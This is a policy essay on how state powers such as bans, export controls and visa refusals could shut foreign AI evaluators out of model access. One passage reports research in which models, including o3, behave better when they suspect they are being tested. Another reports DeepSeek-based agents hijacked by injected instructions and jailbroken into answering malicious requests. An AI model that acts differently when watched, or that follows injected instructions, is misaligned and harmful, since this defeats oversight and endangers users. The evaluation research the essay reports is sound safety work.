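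Under Georgia's amendment of April 2025, a foreign donor needs the government's consent for a grant, and a recipient who takes the money without that consent owes a fine of twice the amount. The government doesn't have to accuse the donor of anything. A refusal may harm a small local group that depends on foreign grants as much as a ban on the donor would, but the group can still read the donor's reports and meet its staff.

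The bill that Hungary's ruling party introduced in May 2025 was closest to Russia's method, because it would have let the government list organisations on a broadly worded security ground. It targeted groups in Hungary and their foreign funding. Listed groups would also have lost access to the share of income tax that Hungarians can assign to charities. The ruling party postponed the vote in June 2025 after large protests.

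Hungary was also subject to the EU's Court of Justice, which ruled in June 2020 against a 2017 law that made foreign-funded NGOs register and label themselves. Hungary repealed the law the following year. Russia lost a comparable case at the European Court of Human Rights but changed nothing in response. Neither China nor India is subject to an international human rights court, so the only judges who could stop either government from misusing such a power are its own.

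### Foreign bodies that study technology

China has already acted against a foreign organisation whose work resembles an AI evaluator's. TechInsights, a Canadian company, takes chips apart to find out how they work and who made them. On 9 October 2025 China's Ministry of Commerce put it on the "unreliable entity list", along with several of its subsidiaries and some defence companies. About a week earlier, Bloomberg had reported TechInsights' finding that Huawei's best AI chips contained parts from Taiwan and South Korea. This was embarrassing for Huawei, which China presents as proof of its independence from foreign suppliers.

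The ministry said it was protecting national sovereignty, security and development interests. Its spokesperson accused the listed organisations, as a group, of military cooperation with Taiwan, hostile remarks about China, or helping foreign governments suppress Chinese companies. Only the last two accusations could easily apply to TechInsights. The listing barred the company from trading with China or investing there, and barred people and organisations in China from doing business with it or sending it data.

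China's listing of TechInsights is the best evidence that a state might treat unwelcome technical findings as a security matter. But the listing came during a trade dispute with the United States, on the same day China announced new export controls on rare earths, so it may have been a bargaining move as much as a response to the report. Unlike Russia's law, the rules on the list don't make it an offence to take part in a listed organisation's activities. They let a listed company state its case and apply for removal, though they don't mention an appeal to a court. TechInsights could still buy Huawei products abroad and take them apart, but an AI evaluator that needed access to a Chinese developer's systems would have no similar workaround.

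The United States has used its immigration law against foreign critics of technology companies. On 23 December 2025 the State Department announced visa bans on five Europeans, whom it accused of pressuring American platforms to censor Americans. One was Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had promoted the EU's law on online platforms. The others ran nonprofits that track hate speech or disinformation: Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index, and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg and Josephine Ballon of the German group HateAid.

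Ahmed's group also tests AI. In August 2025 it published a report on the harmful advice ChatGPT gave to researchers posing as 13-year-olds. The State Department complained about content moderation and did not mention this work.

The legal ground was almost as broad as Russia's. The Immigration and Nationality Act lets the secretary of state exclude a foreigner whose presence could have "potentially serious adverse foreign policy consequences". Unlike Russia's law, however, it protects people from exclusion over statements or associations that would be lawful in the United States, unless the secretary personally decides that a compelling foreign policy interest outweighs this protection and informs Congress.

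The effect was also much narrower. The bans covered five people but not their organisations, which could still publish in the United States, take American donations and work with American partners. Someone who had never lived in the United States would find it hard to challenge a visa ban, because American courts rarely review such decisions. But Ahmed was a permanent resident with an American wife and child. He sued on 24 December, and the next day a federal judge in New York temporarily barred the government from detaining him.

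Sanctions law goes further than either of these measures and is the closest American equivalent to Russia's ban. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, a president who declares an emergency over a foreign threat can freeze a foreign organisation's property and forbid Americans to deal with it. Deliberate violations carry up to 20 years in prison, longer than any sentence in Russia's undesirable-organisation law. In September 2025 the State Department used the act to sanction three Palestinian human rights groups, Al-Haq, Al Mezan and the Palestinian Centre for Human Rights, saying they had helped the International Criminal Court investigate Israelis.

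Tarnavsky's claim that Russia only wanted the same tool as Western governments is therefore partly right. The US executive branch can cut a foreign NGO off from its American banks, donors and partners because of what it investigates. But Congress exempted "informational materials" from the act, so Americans can still read, share and publish a sanctioned group's reports, whereas a Russian risks a fine for posting a link. American courts have also limited these sanctions. In July 2025 a federal judge in Maine stopped the government from punishing two Americans for helping the criminal court's prosecutor, ruling that the restriction probably violated their freedom of speech.

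### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The best-documented American use of a security label in a dispute about AI involved a domestic company, Anthropic, which had supplied its Claude models to US defence and intelligence agencies since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". The company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave it three days to agree to the Pentagon's terms.

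After Anthropic refused, President Trump told every federal agency on 27 February to stop using its products. Hegseth ordered his department to designate the company a "supply chain risk", a label for suppliers that might spy on or sabotage government systems. He also banned defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. The department made the designation formal in early March.

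The Pentagon relied on two different statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled mostly in Anthropic's favour on 27 August. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found that the government's whole case was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three measures it was meant to justify. The government first suggested that Anthropic could interfere with its models during a military operation, but dropped that claim because the company had no access to the models once the Pentagon had installed them. It then argued that Anthropic might supply a sabotaged update and could not be trusted, citing the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

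Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and that its security reasons appeared to be a pretext. The day after the designation became final, a senior Pentagon official had written to the company that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract. Lin also found no legal authority for the order to contractors, which she called a "secondary boycott". Of the government's actions, that order most resembled Russia's law, because it tried to cut off everyone who dealt with the target.

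On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, upheld the designation under the second statute, rejecting Anthropic's challenge by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, found that Hegseth was responsible for weighing the risks of a new technology and had stayed within the law and the constitution, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority saw "ample support" for the designation.

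The judges' questions at a hearing in May help explain the disagreement. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Katsas worried the model was unpredictable and might not work as the government wanted, and that Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who later dissented, said she saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach". Lin had already considered the black-box argument and noted that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier in this respect than other models. If opacity were enough, the Pentagon could exclude any AI company.

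There is a serious argument for the majority's position. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that national security cannot end judicial review, but argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates when it reserves control over lawful military uses. A government is entitled to buy from someone else for that reason. Lin agreed that the Pentagon could choose its suppliers, but objected to the much broader penalties.

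Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and by 20 November the court had not decided whether to do so. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) says the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Anthropic was in a far better position than an organisation on Russia's register. Its customers outside government could keep using Claude, and nobody risked prison for working with it. The statute also gives an excluded company 60 days to appeal in court, as Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*. According to an analysis in Lawfare, a government-wide exclusion under that statute would have required separate orders from the homeland security secretary and the director of national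 intelligence, with 30 days' notice and a chance to respond. Russia gave the four organisations that later sued no chance to respond before it banned them.

But court review protected Anthropic less than these rights suggest. In April the appeals court had refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It gave more weight to the military's freedom to choose its technology during an active conflict than to one company's financial losses. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. That court's preliminary order prevented most of the damage. Few nonprofits could pay for two lawsuits or survive a similar loss while waiting for a ruling.

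A foreign evaluator would also have a weaker legal case than Anthropic. Lin's ruling rested largely on the First Amendment, but the US Supreme Court held in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2020) that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. An evaluator in London with no American office could not claim that the US government had violated its freedom of speech. Its American partners could claim a violation of their own, as the two Americans in Maine did.

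## How such powers could be used against AI evaluators and safety nonprofits

The argument's fourth premise is that AI evaluators and safety nonprofits depend on things a government can cut off. How much they do varies with the work. Someone in London who types questions into a foreign chatbot needs only an account and an internet connection. A team that wants to study a model's internal workings before release needs the developer's permission, confidential documents, several weeks and sometimes a visa, and a government can interfere with all of these.

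### What a foreign evaluator needs

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides an evaluator's access into three parts: what the evaluator can do with the model, what the developer tells it, and how long it has. The paper then defines three levels of access.

At Access Level 1 (AL1), evaluators have black-box access, so they can send the model prompts and read its answers. They also get more than customers do, including a version of the model without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, the ability to switch off the filters around it, and a view of its "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out before it answers. AL2 adds "grey-box" access, which lets evaluators see how likely the model was to choose each word and train it further on their own data, which may bring out dangerous abilities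 that ordinary prompts miss. AL3 is white-box access, which lets them inspect and alter the model's internal states as it runs. At this level they can also read the full reports of the developer's own tests.

Charnock and colleagues think the leading developers could offer AL2 today, but many evaluators don't even get AL1, partly because they have little time. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code that helps developers show they comply with the EU's AI Act, calls for at least 20 working days for most evaluations. Outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week at most. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new tests or repeat ones that failed. As of January 2026, no outside evaluator appeared to have tried white-box testing on a closed model, one that the developer keeps on its own servers.

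Brundage and colleagues ask how much to trust an audit's conclusions. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) range from a short test of one system to permanent inspection of a whole company.

| Level | Length | Access | What auditors could detect | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks | Black-box, plus some confidential information | Dangers that standard tests reveal | $300,000–$600,000 |
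| AAL-2 | Months | Grey-box, internal records, staff interviews | Careless practice and cherry-picked results | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Years | White-box, and authority to examine anything | Most concealment | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Everything, including hardware and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, such as secret training runs | Several million dollars a year |

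The costs are rough estimates, and only the first level describes what evaluators already do. Brundage and colleagues hoped AAL-2 would become possible during 2026, considered AAL-3 very difficult and thought AAL-4 was not yet feasible.

An evaluator can do most of the work for AAL-1 from abroad. At the higher levels it needs to question staff, read minutes and eventually visit data centres, so it depends much more on the country where the developer is based. Brundage and colleagues suggest AAL-4 for purposes such as checking that the United States and China are keeping an agreement on AI safety. Neither country would trust an audit by the other's inspectors, so the auditors would probably have to come from several countries. But they might need security clearances, which governments rarely give to foreigners.

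Some of the safeguards that reassure developers also make foreign evaluators easier to exclude. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies could show their most sensitive documents only in a supervised room on their own premises, but an evaluator who can't get a visa couldn't read them there. They also suggest that evaluators could work with a model's internals through a remote interface, so that the model never leaves the developer's servers. The developer can switch off that interface at any time, and a government can order the developer to do so.

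Evaluators' remaining needs are money and the freedom to publish, neither of which they fully control now. According to Brundage and colleagues, most assessments that use confidential information are done under individually negotiated contracts that the public rarely sees. These contracts let developers influence the timing, the scope and what the evaluator publishes. Hatheway (2026) points out in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that organisations without a relationship with the developers often can't get full access to models.

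### Why black-box testing may not be enough

Evaluators could avoid much of this dependence by using only black-box tests. But Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that such tests are becoming less reliable because models increasingly recognise them. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Several recent models, including Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, have speculated in their chains of thought that they were being tested.

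Apollo and OpenAI measured how reasoning about being in a test affects the behaviour of o3, an OpenAI model, by editing its chain of thought. Removing this reasoning raised the model's rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting it lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. Evaluators with standard black-box access can't run this experiment, because they can at best read the model's reasoning.

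Reading a model's written reasoning isn't always enough either, since the model may suspect a test without saying so. Anthropic used tools that interpret internal states to look for such cases in its Mythos Preview model. It found signs of unstated suspicion at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for stated suspicion. Apollo Research therefore wants developers to give outside evaluators access to internal states by default wherever this problem is plausible. It also wants evaluators to have the same kinds of access as a developer's own testers, unless the developer can show that they don't need it.

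Apollo sells evaluations, so it would benefit from deeper access. It wrote the piece with AVERI, where Brundage works, and two of Charnock's co-authors contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three separate groups would be. The o3 experiment is harder to dismiss, because OpenAI took part and had no obvious reason to exaggerate its own model's faults.

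If Apollo is right, evaluators will increasingly need the kinds of access that a government can most easily block. The table matches each kind of access to powers that could block it.

| Need | Power that could cut it | Governments with such a power |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Ban on projects and cooperation; export control | Russia; United States |
| Technical information | Export control on what foreigners may see | United States |
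| Time | Slow licences or visas; a government's claim to test first | United States |
| Staff who can travel | Entry ban | Russia; United States |
| Payment, and grants to partners | Ban on bank transfers; compulsory permission for foreign money | Russia; India |
| Local partners | Participation offence; compulsory official sponsor | Russia; China |
| Freedom to publish | Ban on distributing material; blocked website | Russia |

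Most of these powers affect one or two needs, but a Russian-style designation affects nearly all of those needs at once, so it is worth examining in detail.

### A hypothetical ban on an evaluator

In this hypothetical case, a country has a law like Russia's, courts that read it as broadly as Russian courts do, and a national AI developer that the government presents as proof of the country's technological independence. The developer wants foreign customers, so it hires an evaluator in London. The contract gives the evaluator AL1 access for 20 working days, half its fee in advance and the right to publish. Two researchers at a local university help design the tests.

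An evaluator could report that a model helps people break into computer networks far more often than its developer had claimed. A month later, prosecutors could designate the evaluator as undesirable, saying the report undermined confidence in a strategic industry, much as Russian prosecutors objected to ratings of how open public bodies were.

The contract ends almost immediately. The evaluator is no longer allowed to run projects in the country, and a manager who renewed its access to the model could be taking part in its activities. The company's fine would be trivial, but the manager could go to prison for a repeat offence. The developer therefore cancels the evaluator's access, even if its own engineers found the report useful. The developer also loses a way to show customers that it has fixed the problem, because the evaluator can't test the corrected model before release.

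When the developer tries to pay the second half of the fee, its bank refuses the transfer and reports it to the authorities. The developer could pay through a subsidiary abroad, but that might count as financing a banned organisation. A fee for finished work isn't a donation, but few finance directors would want to rely on that distinction as a defence against criminal charges.

The two university researchers broke no law when they designed the tests, but now they have to stop. They can't help with a second report, and if the law applies to citizens abroad, as Russia's has since 2021, they can't go to the evaluator's workshop in London. Their university would probably ask them to take the first report off their web pages. A citizen of the country who works at the evaluator's London office would have to choose between keeping the job and visiting home safely.

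Anyone in the country who shared the report would risk a fine, and a criminal charge for doing it again, even if the report was technical and its findings were correct. A journalist might be safe describing the findings without a link or a quotation, but an editor couldn't be sure. The ban would also cover any test questions and software the evaluator had published. A local start-up that included them in its own public safety tests would be distributing banned material, so other developers in the country might test their models less well.

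The developer itself could break the law by leaving old links online. AI companies often publish a "system card" with a new model, which describes its abilities and the tests it has been through. Suppose that a year earlier the same evaluator had tested a previous model and found little wrong, and that the developer had linked to the results in that model's system card. Under the reasoning that Russian courts applied to the Andrey Rylkov Foundation's old web page, the developer would be committing an offence until it deleted the link, so the ban would remove favourable results as well as critical ones.

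The evaluator would survive a ban. Its report would stay online outside the country, and the foreign customers it was commissioned for could still read it. They might take more notice of it after the ban. The evaluator could also test the public version of the model from London, unless the developer blocked its access.

The ban would achieve much less if the developer had released the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone who downloads them has white-box access without asking for permission. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that the most-downloaded models on the sharing site Hugging Face are the Qwen family, made by the Chinese company Alibaba. A Chinese ban on a British evaluator would not affect the evaluator's copies of Qwen, but it would still prevent the evaluator from interviewing staff, seeing the training data or testing a model before its release.

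Banning one evaluator could also put pressure on the others, even if the government never designates them. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditors may soften their findings if they think a client's future business depends on it. Evaluators who fear a ban could do the same. This effect would be hard to detect, since it would consist of milder reports and of tests that nobody ran.

### A hypothetical ban on a grant-maker

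A safety nonprofit that doesn't test models has no model access to lose, so a ban would affect it differently. Suppose the same government also designates a foreign foundation that helped fund the London evaluator, gives grants to a university laboratory in the country and runs an open letter calling for a pause in AI development.

The bank blocks the laboratory's grant. If the bank has to refuse every transaction with the foundation, the laboratory also can't return unspent money. Citizens who signed the open letter before the ban have done nothing wrong, but their names are still on a banned organisation's website. A cautious lawyer would advise them to ask the foundation only once to remove their names, since a longer correspondence might look like cooperation.

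People in the country could still call for a pause on their own, but they would have to be careful about using the foundation's slogans or arguments. Russian courts convicted members of the Open Russia movement partly because it shared a name with a designated organisation. This would hurt a campaign, which works by reaching the public, more than an evaluator whose main readers are specialists abroad.

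Banning a funder also makes it easier to act against the groups it funds, as Russian prosecutors found with the National Endowment for Democracy. A government could first designate a foundation that funds an AI evaluator. It could then cite the grant to act against the evaluator, without having to mention the evaluator's report.

### RAND and the Russian register

Russia's register already includes the RAND Corporation, a large American think tank that studies the risks of AI. Its work covers questions such as how developers can stop thieves from copying their models. The Moscow Times' *Russia Outlaws U.S.-Based RAND Corporation as ‘Undesirable’* (2023) reports that the Justice Ministry listed RAND on 6 December 2023 without giving a reason.

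RAND had published extensively on the Russian military since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and this is a much more likely motive for the ban than its work on AI. The case therefore doesn't show that Russia objects to AI safety research, but the ban also covers RAND's AI papers, just as the ban on RUSI covers RUSI's.

If the 2024 amendment also covers state AI institutes, a Russian ban would barely affect Britain's, since the models it most needs access to are American. The ban would do more harm to Russian researchers who wanted to use the institute's published methods.

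### Accusations of foreign influence in the United States

In the United States, politicians and journalists have attacked the funding and motives of groups that warn about AI. The earlier requests by Senator Cruz and Representative Gooden concerned foreign influence on AI policy, but the accusations of September 2026 were more varied.

*Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026), a Washington Examiner investigation, alleged that organisations warning about AI's harms had backing from allies of Anthropic. A law on foreign influence could not address these alleged hidden ties, because Anthropic is an American company. In the same month, *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the Trump administration had accused effective altruism of promoting AI "doom". Effective altruism is a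 movement that tries to find the most useful ways of doing good, and its donors have paid for much of the work on AI safety. The administration's critics responded that the attacks were a distraction from growing public concern about AI risk.

The allegations about China mostly concern opponents of data centres. *Sen Tom Cotton urges DOJ to probe Chinese bid* (Nomani, 2026) reports that Senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department in June to investigate an influence campaign against American AI infrastructure, allegedly funded by the businessman Neville Roy Singham. According to *China ‘throwing gasoline on the fire’ in AI data centers race* (Nomani and Mizell, 2026), two House Republicans, Jason Smith and John Moolenaar, alleged in September that the Chinese Communist Party was using tax-exempt organisations for a similar campaign, and wanted the tax authorities to investigate.

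A tax investigation is a milder threat than designation. A nonprofit that loses its tax exemption may also lose many donors, but it can keep operating and people can keep working with it. Still, officials could easily extend the threat from campaigners to evaluators. An official who wanted to accuse METR of foreign influence could point to its British and European funding, although being paid to run tests is very different from acting on a foreign government's orders.

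### An export order that excluded every foreigner

The strongest American measure so far targeted an AI company rather than nonprofits. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using them. The order applied to foreigners both inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) describes it as the first export control aimed at specific AI models.

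The government's letter did not explain its security concern in detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed only minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Because the company could not block only foreigners, it disabled both models for everyone.

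In the weeks before the launch, Britain's AI Security Institute had tested the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable alongside the US government and several private organisations. After 12 June, the order, as worded, would have barred the institute's foreign staff from examining the model again, for instance to check the reported jailbreak. It applied to foreign testers whether they worked for a hostile state, an allied one or an American nonprofit.

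The last of these matters because many evaluators have international teams. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note for clients, advises developers to consider whether they need controls on the nationality of their users. If such an order lasted, an evaluator in California might have to withhold results from its foreign staff that their American colleagues could see. Five months earlier, *Frontier AI Auditing* had noted in a footnote that export controls can restrict what foreign nationals are allowed to see.

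The order did not stop foreign evaluators from testing Anthropic's other models, publishing what they already knew, taking American money or working with American partners on other projects. It was also short-lived. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted it on 30 June. By then it had cut off security specialists in partner countries who were using the models to defend computer networks, and a legal start-up called Legion had sued because its developers in Canada had lost access. Fiona Phillips, a lawyer quoted by SC Media UK, said that traditional export controls generally set out their restrictions in advance so that companies can plan, whereas this one came with little notice.

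Such an order would be a very clumsy way to silence one critical evaluator, because it would also deprive a developer of all its foreign customers. But export controls usually work through licences. A government could keep a control in place, license ordinary customers and most testers, and leave one evaluator's application unanswered. That would do the developer little harm and attract less attention than a public ban.

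### Testing by invitation

A government can also become the main tester and influence who else gets to see a model. In May 2026 the US government's institute, then still called CAISI, announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it had with Anthropic and OpenAI. Hatheway objects that CAISI isn't independent of the industry, because its agreements are voluntary and it focuses on security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The agreements don't stop a developer from also inviting a foreign evaluator.

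An executive order in June went further. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, it told officials to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and decide which results would make a model a "covered frontier model". Developers may volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", whom the government helps choose.

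Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House finished the detailed framework by its 1 August deadline but would not say what was in it or who had seen it. The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. That month the government reached an agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued under the Freedom of Information Act. The Office of the National Cyber Director later refused to hand over key documents anyway, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

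In *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, a critique from the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) accepts that officials should keep some details secret so that attackers can't use them, but sees no reason to hide the definition of a covered model, the criteria for judging one or the names of the trusted partners. Without this information, outsiders can't tell whether a model passed on its merits or because the company had friends in the White House.

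The secrecy can leave a foreign evaluator knowing less about its status than an organisation banned under Russia's law, which can at least find itself on the register. An evaluator that never becomes a trusted partner may not know whether officials rejected it, the developer preferred someone else or nobody considered it. It is otherwise much better off than a banned organisation, since it can publish, take payment, cooperate with Americans and test the model once the public can use it. But it loses the chance to find a dangerous fault before release, when the developer can still fix it without putting users at risk.

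Developers may also exclude foreign evaluators without being ordered to. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to Britain's AI Security Institute, though comparable American organisations got access (summarised in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*). This was reportedly the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. British officials feared that American AI companies were becoming protectionist to please the Trump administration.

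Anthropic did not publicly explain its decision, which may have been a one-off made for ordinary commercial or practical reasons. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release only days earlier. But Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court, and the Commerce Department had recently shut down two of its models. RUSI had warned in the summer that a company in that position has little power to refuse Washington's requests, even formally voluntary ones. If officials did want the British kept out, they would not have needed a legal power to do so.

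Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change (not the McBride who reviewed the Russian law) expects more of this. He argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and so could see a British-led network of institutes that depends on early access to American models as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. That resembles the Russian complaint about foreign interference, but it is McBride's interpretation of American attitudes, and no official has used it to justify excluding the institute.

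The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex drew a different lesson from the episode, saying that an institute which relies on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing compulsory. The EU has partly done this through Articles 91 and 92 of its AI Act, which let the European AI Office demand information about general-purpose models, evaluate them and appoint independent experts to evaluate them on its behalf. These powers are in a published law, so developers can find out when they apply.

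An evaluator working for the AI Office would therefore have a stronger claim to access an American model than one relying on an invitation. But if the American government issued another order like the one in June, a developer with European customers could owe the AI Office access that American law forbade it to give. The company's servers, most of its staff and its largest government customer are in the United States, so it would probably obey the American government first.

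## Where AI evaluators differ from election monitors

The argument's fifth premise is that a government could shut out AI evaluators much as Russia shut out election monitors, despite the differences between them. Some of these differences protect evaluators well. Anyone can download a published model and test it at home, but election monitors can't inspect a polling station remotely. Other differences leave evaluators more exposed, above all their access to dangerous secrets. The premise is therefore strongest for evaluators who need a developer's cooperation and weakest for those who test published models.

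### What they judge

Governments have less reason to block AI evaluators than election monitors. An election monitor reports on whether a government won power fairly, and a bad report can lead to mass protests. An AI evaluator usually reports on a company's product. A finding that a chatbot helps people write malware embarrasses its developer but doesn't threaten the government, which may want to know about the problem too.

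Governments have more reason to block foreign evaluators when they treat AI as a measure of national strength. In 2026 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed that the Commerce Department publish a national security assessment within 72 hours of each major model release in China. Huxiu (2026), a Chinese news site, published a translation whose introduction dismissed the alleged threats as a way of lobbying the American state to suppress China. The introduction was an editor's opinion about a think tank, and the site did let its readers see the report. But an official who shared that opinion could easily see a foreign evaluator's bad score as an attack on the country.

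### Who lets them in

Russia could keep the OSCE's election observers away by not inviting them. Developers usually invite AI evaluators themselves, so a government that wants to keep evaluators out has to overrule or pressure the developer. That requires a legal power or a credible threat, which makes evaluators somewhat harder to block than election observers.

An evaluator who wants to see inside an unreleased model needs the developer's consent as well as the government's tolerance, and can lose either. These assessments are often voluntary, as Charnock and colleagues note, so a company can end the arrangement without giving reasons, perhaps because an official asked it to. Outsiders might never learn of the official's role, whereas Russia's refusal to invite the OSCE was public.

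### Testing a model from abroad

Statisticians abroad can look for signs of election fraud if the authorities publish results for each polling station, but they can't watch the count. An AI evaluator with a copy of a model's published weights can do much more from a distance, and the developer doesn't have to know. The evaluator can even adapt the model for its own purposes, as *Beyond DeepSeek*, an issue brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, points out.

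The US government tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek this way. NIST, the standards agency that houses the American state institute, published *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* on 30 September 2025. The institute compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, including private ones it had built with universities and other federal agencies. The best American model beat DeepSeek's best on almost all of them. The gap was largest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.

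The security results were worse for DeepSeek. In one test, evaluators gave AI agents ordinary tasks and exposed them to malicious instructions meant to divert them. Agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow those instructions than agents based on leading American models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. When evaluators used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

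Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. The evaluators were more careful, and MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* quotes their disclaimer that the measurements "are known to have methodological limitations" and do not establish that any model is better in general.

Hartford, who makes models without the usual refusals, called the evaluation a political hit piece in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. Hartford objected that outsiders can't check private benchmarks and that the institute didn't test American models for American bias. Hartford also accused the institute of confusing DeepSeek's app, which sends users' data to China, with the downloaded weights, which don't send any data.

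The criticism of private benchmarks is fair, although keeping questions secret also stops developers from training their models on the answers. Hartford's complaint that the institute left out other open models is only partly right, because the institute did include OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose weights are public. The distinction between the app and the weights matters for privacy but much less for hijacking, since running an easily hijacked model on a company's own computers doesn't make it harder to hijack.

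NIST's next major DeepSeek test, reported in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), shows how much an outsider can learn without the developer's help. The evaluators ran the model on cloud-based chips with the settings DeepSeek recommended, and reproduced one of the company's published scores to check their set-up for errors. They concluded that V4 was about eight months behind the best American models, whereas DeepSeek's benchmark results suggested a gap of about two months.

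That estimate depends on a statistical method from school testing, which compares students who answered questions of different difficulty. The probability that model *i* solves task *j* is σ(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*), where θ*ᵢ* is the model's ability, δ*ⱼ* is the task's difficulty and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. After rescaling, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had an ability score of 1,260 and V4 had 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were more than ten times V4's, even though the two were within a few percentage points in mathematics.

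Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, trace most of this difference to three of the nine benchmarks. The institute had kept one private, scored another differently from the public leaderboard, and run V4 on only part of the third and extrapolated the rest. An index from the research group Epoch AI, which applies a similar method to other benchmarks, puts the gap at three to seven months. DeepSeek has conceded a lag of three to six months, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. The institute had committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it probably didn't choose them to make V4 look bad, but the eight-month estimate may still be too high.

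Several groups tested the same model or checked each other's methods without needing permission from DeepSeek or the Chinese government, which is how a technical dispute should go.

Remote testing is harder before a developer publishes the weights. In July 2026 the British and American state institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, a few days after its release and before the planned publication of its weights. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that the way Moonshot hosted the model limited the testers to a selection of hacking tests. They based their overall estimate of the model's hacking ability on one benchmark of 41 tasks.

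Even so, the evaluators found that K3 reached step 17 on average in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. The evaluators had versions of the American closed models with the safeguards switched off.

Evaluators outside government can use the same methods. METR published a preliminary evaluation of DeepSeek and Qwen models in 2025 (listed in Gwern.net's *'DeepSeek' directory*). *Hawkish AI?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, tests DeepSeek for foreign policy biases. Some comparisons don't require running a model. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares eight developers, three of them Chinese, on whether they let outsiders test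 their models before release.

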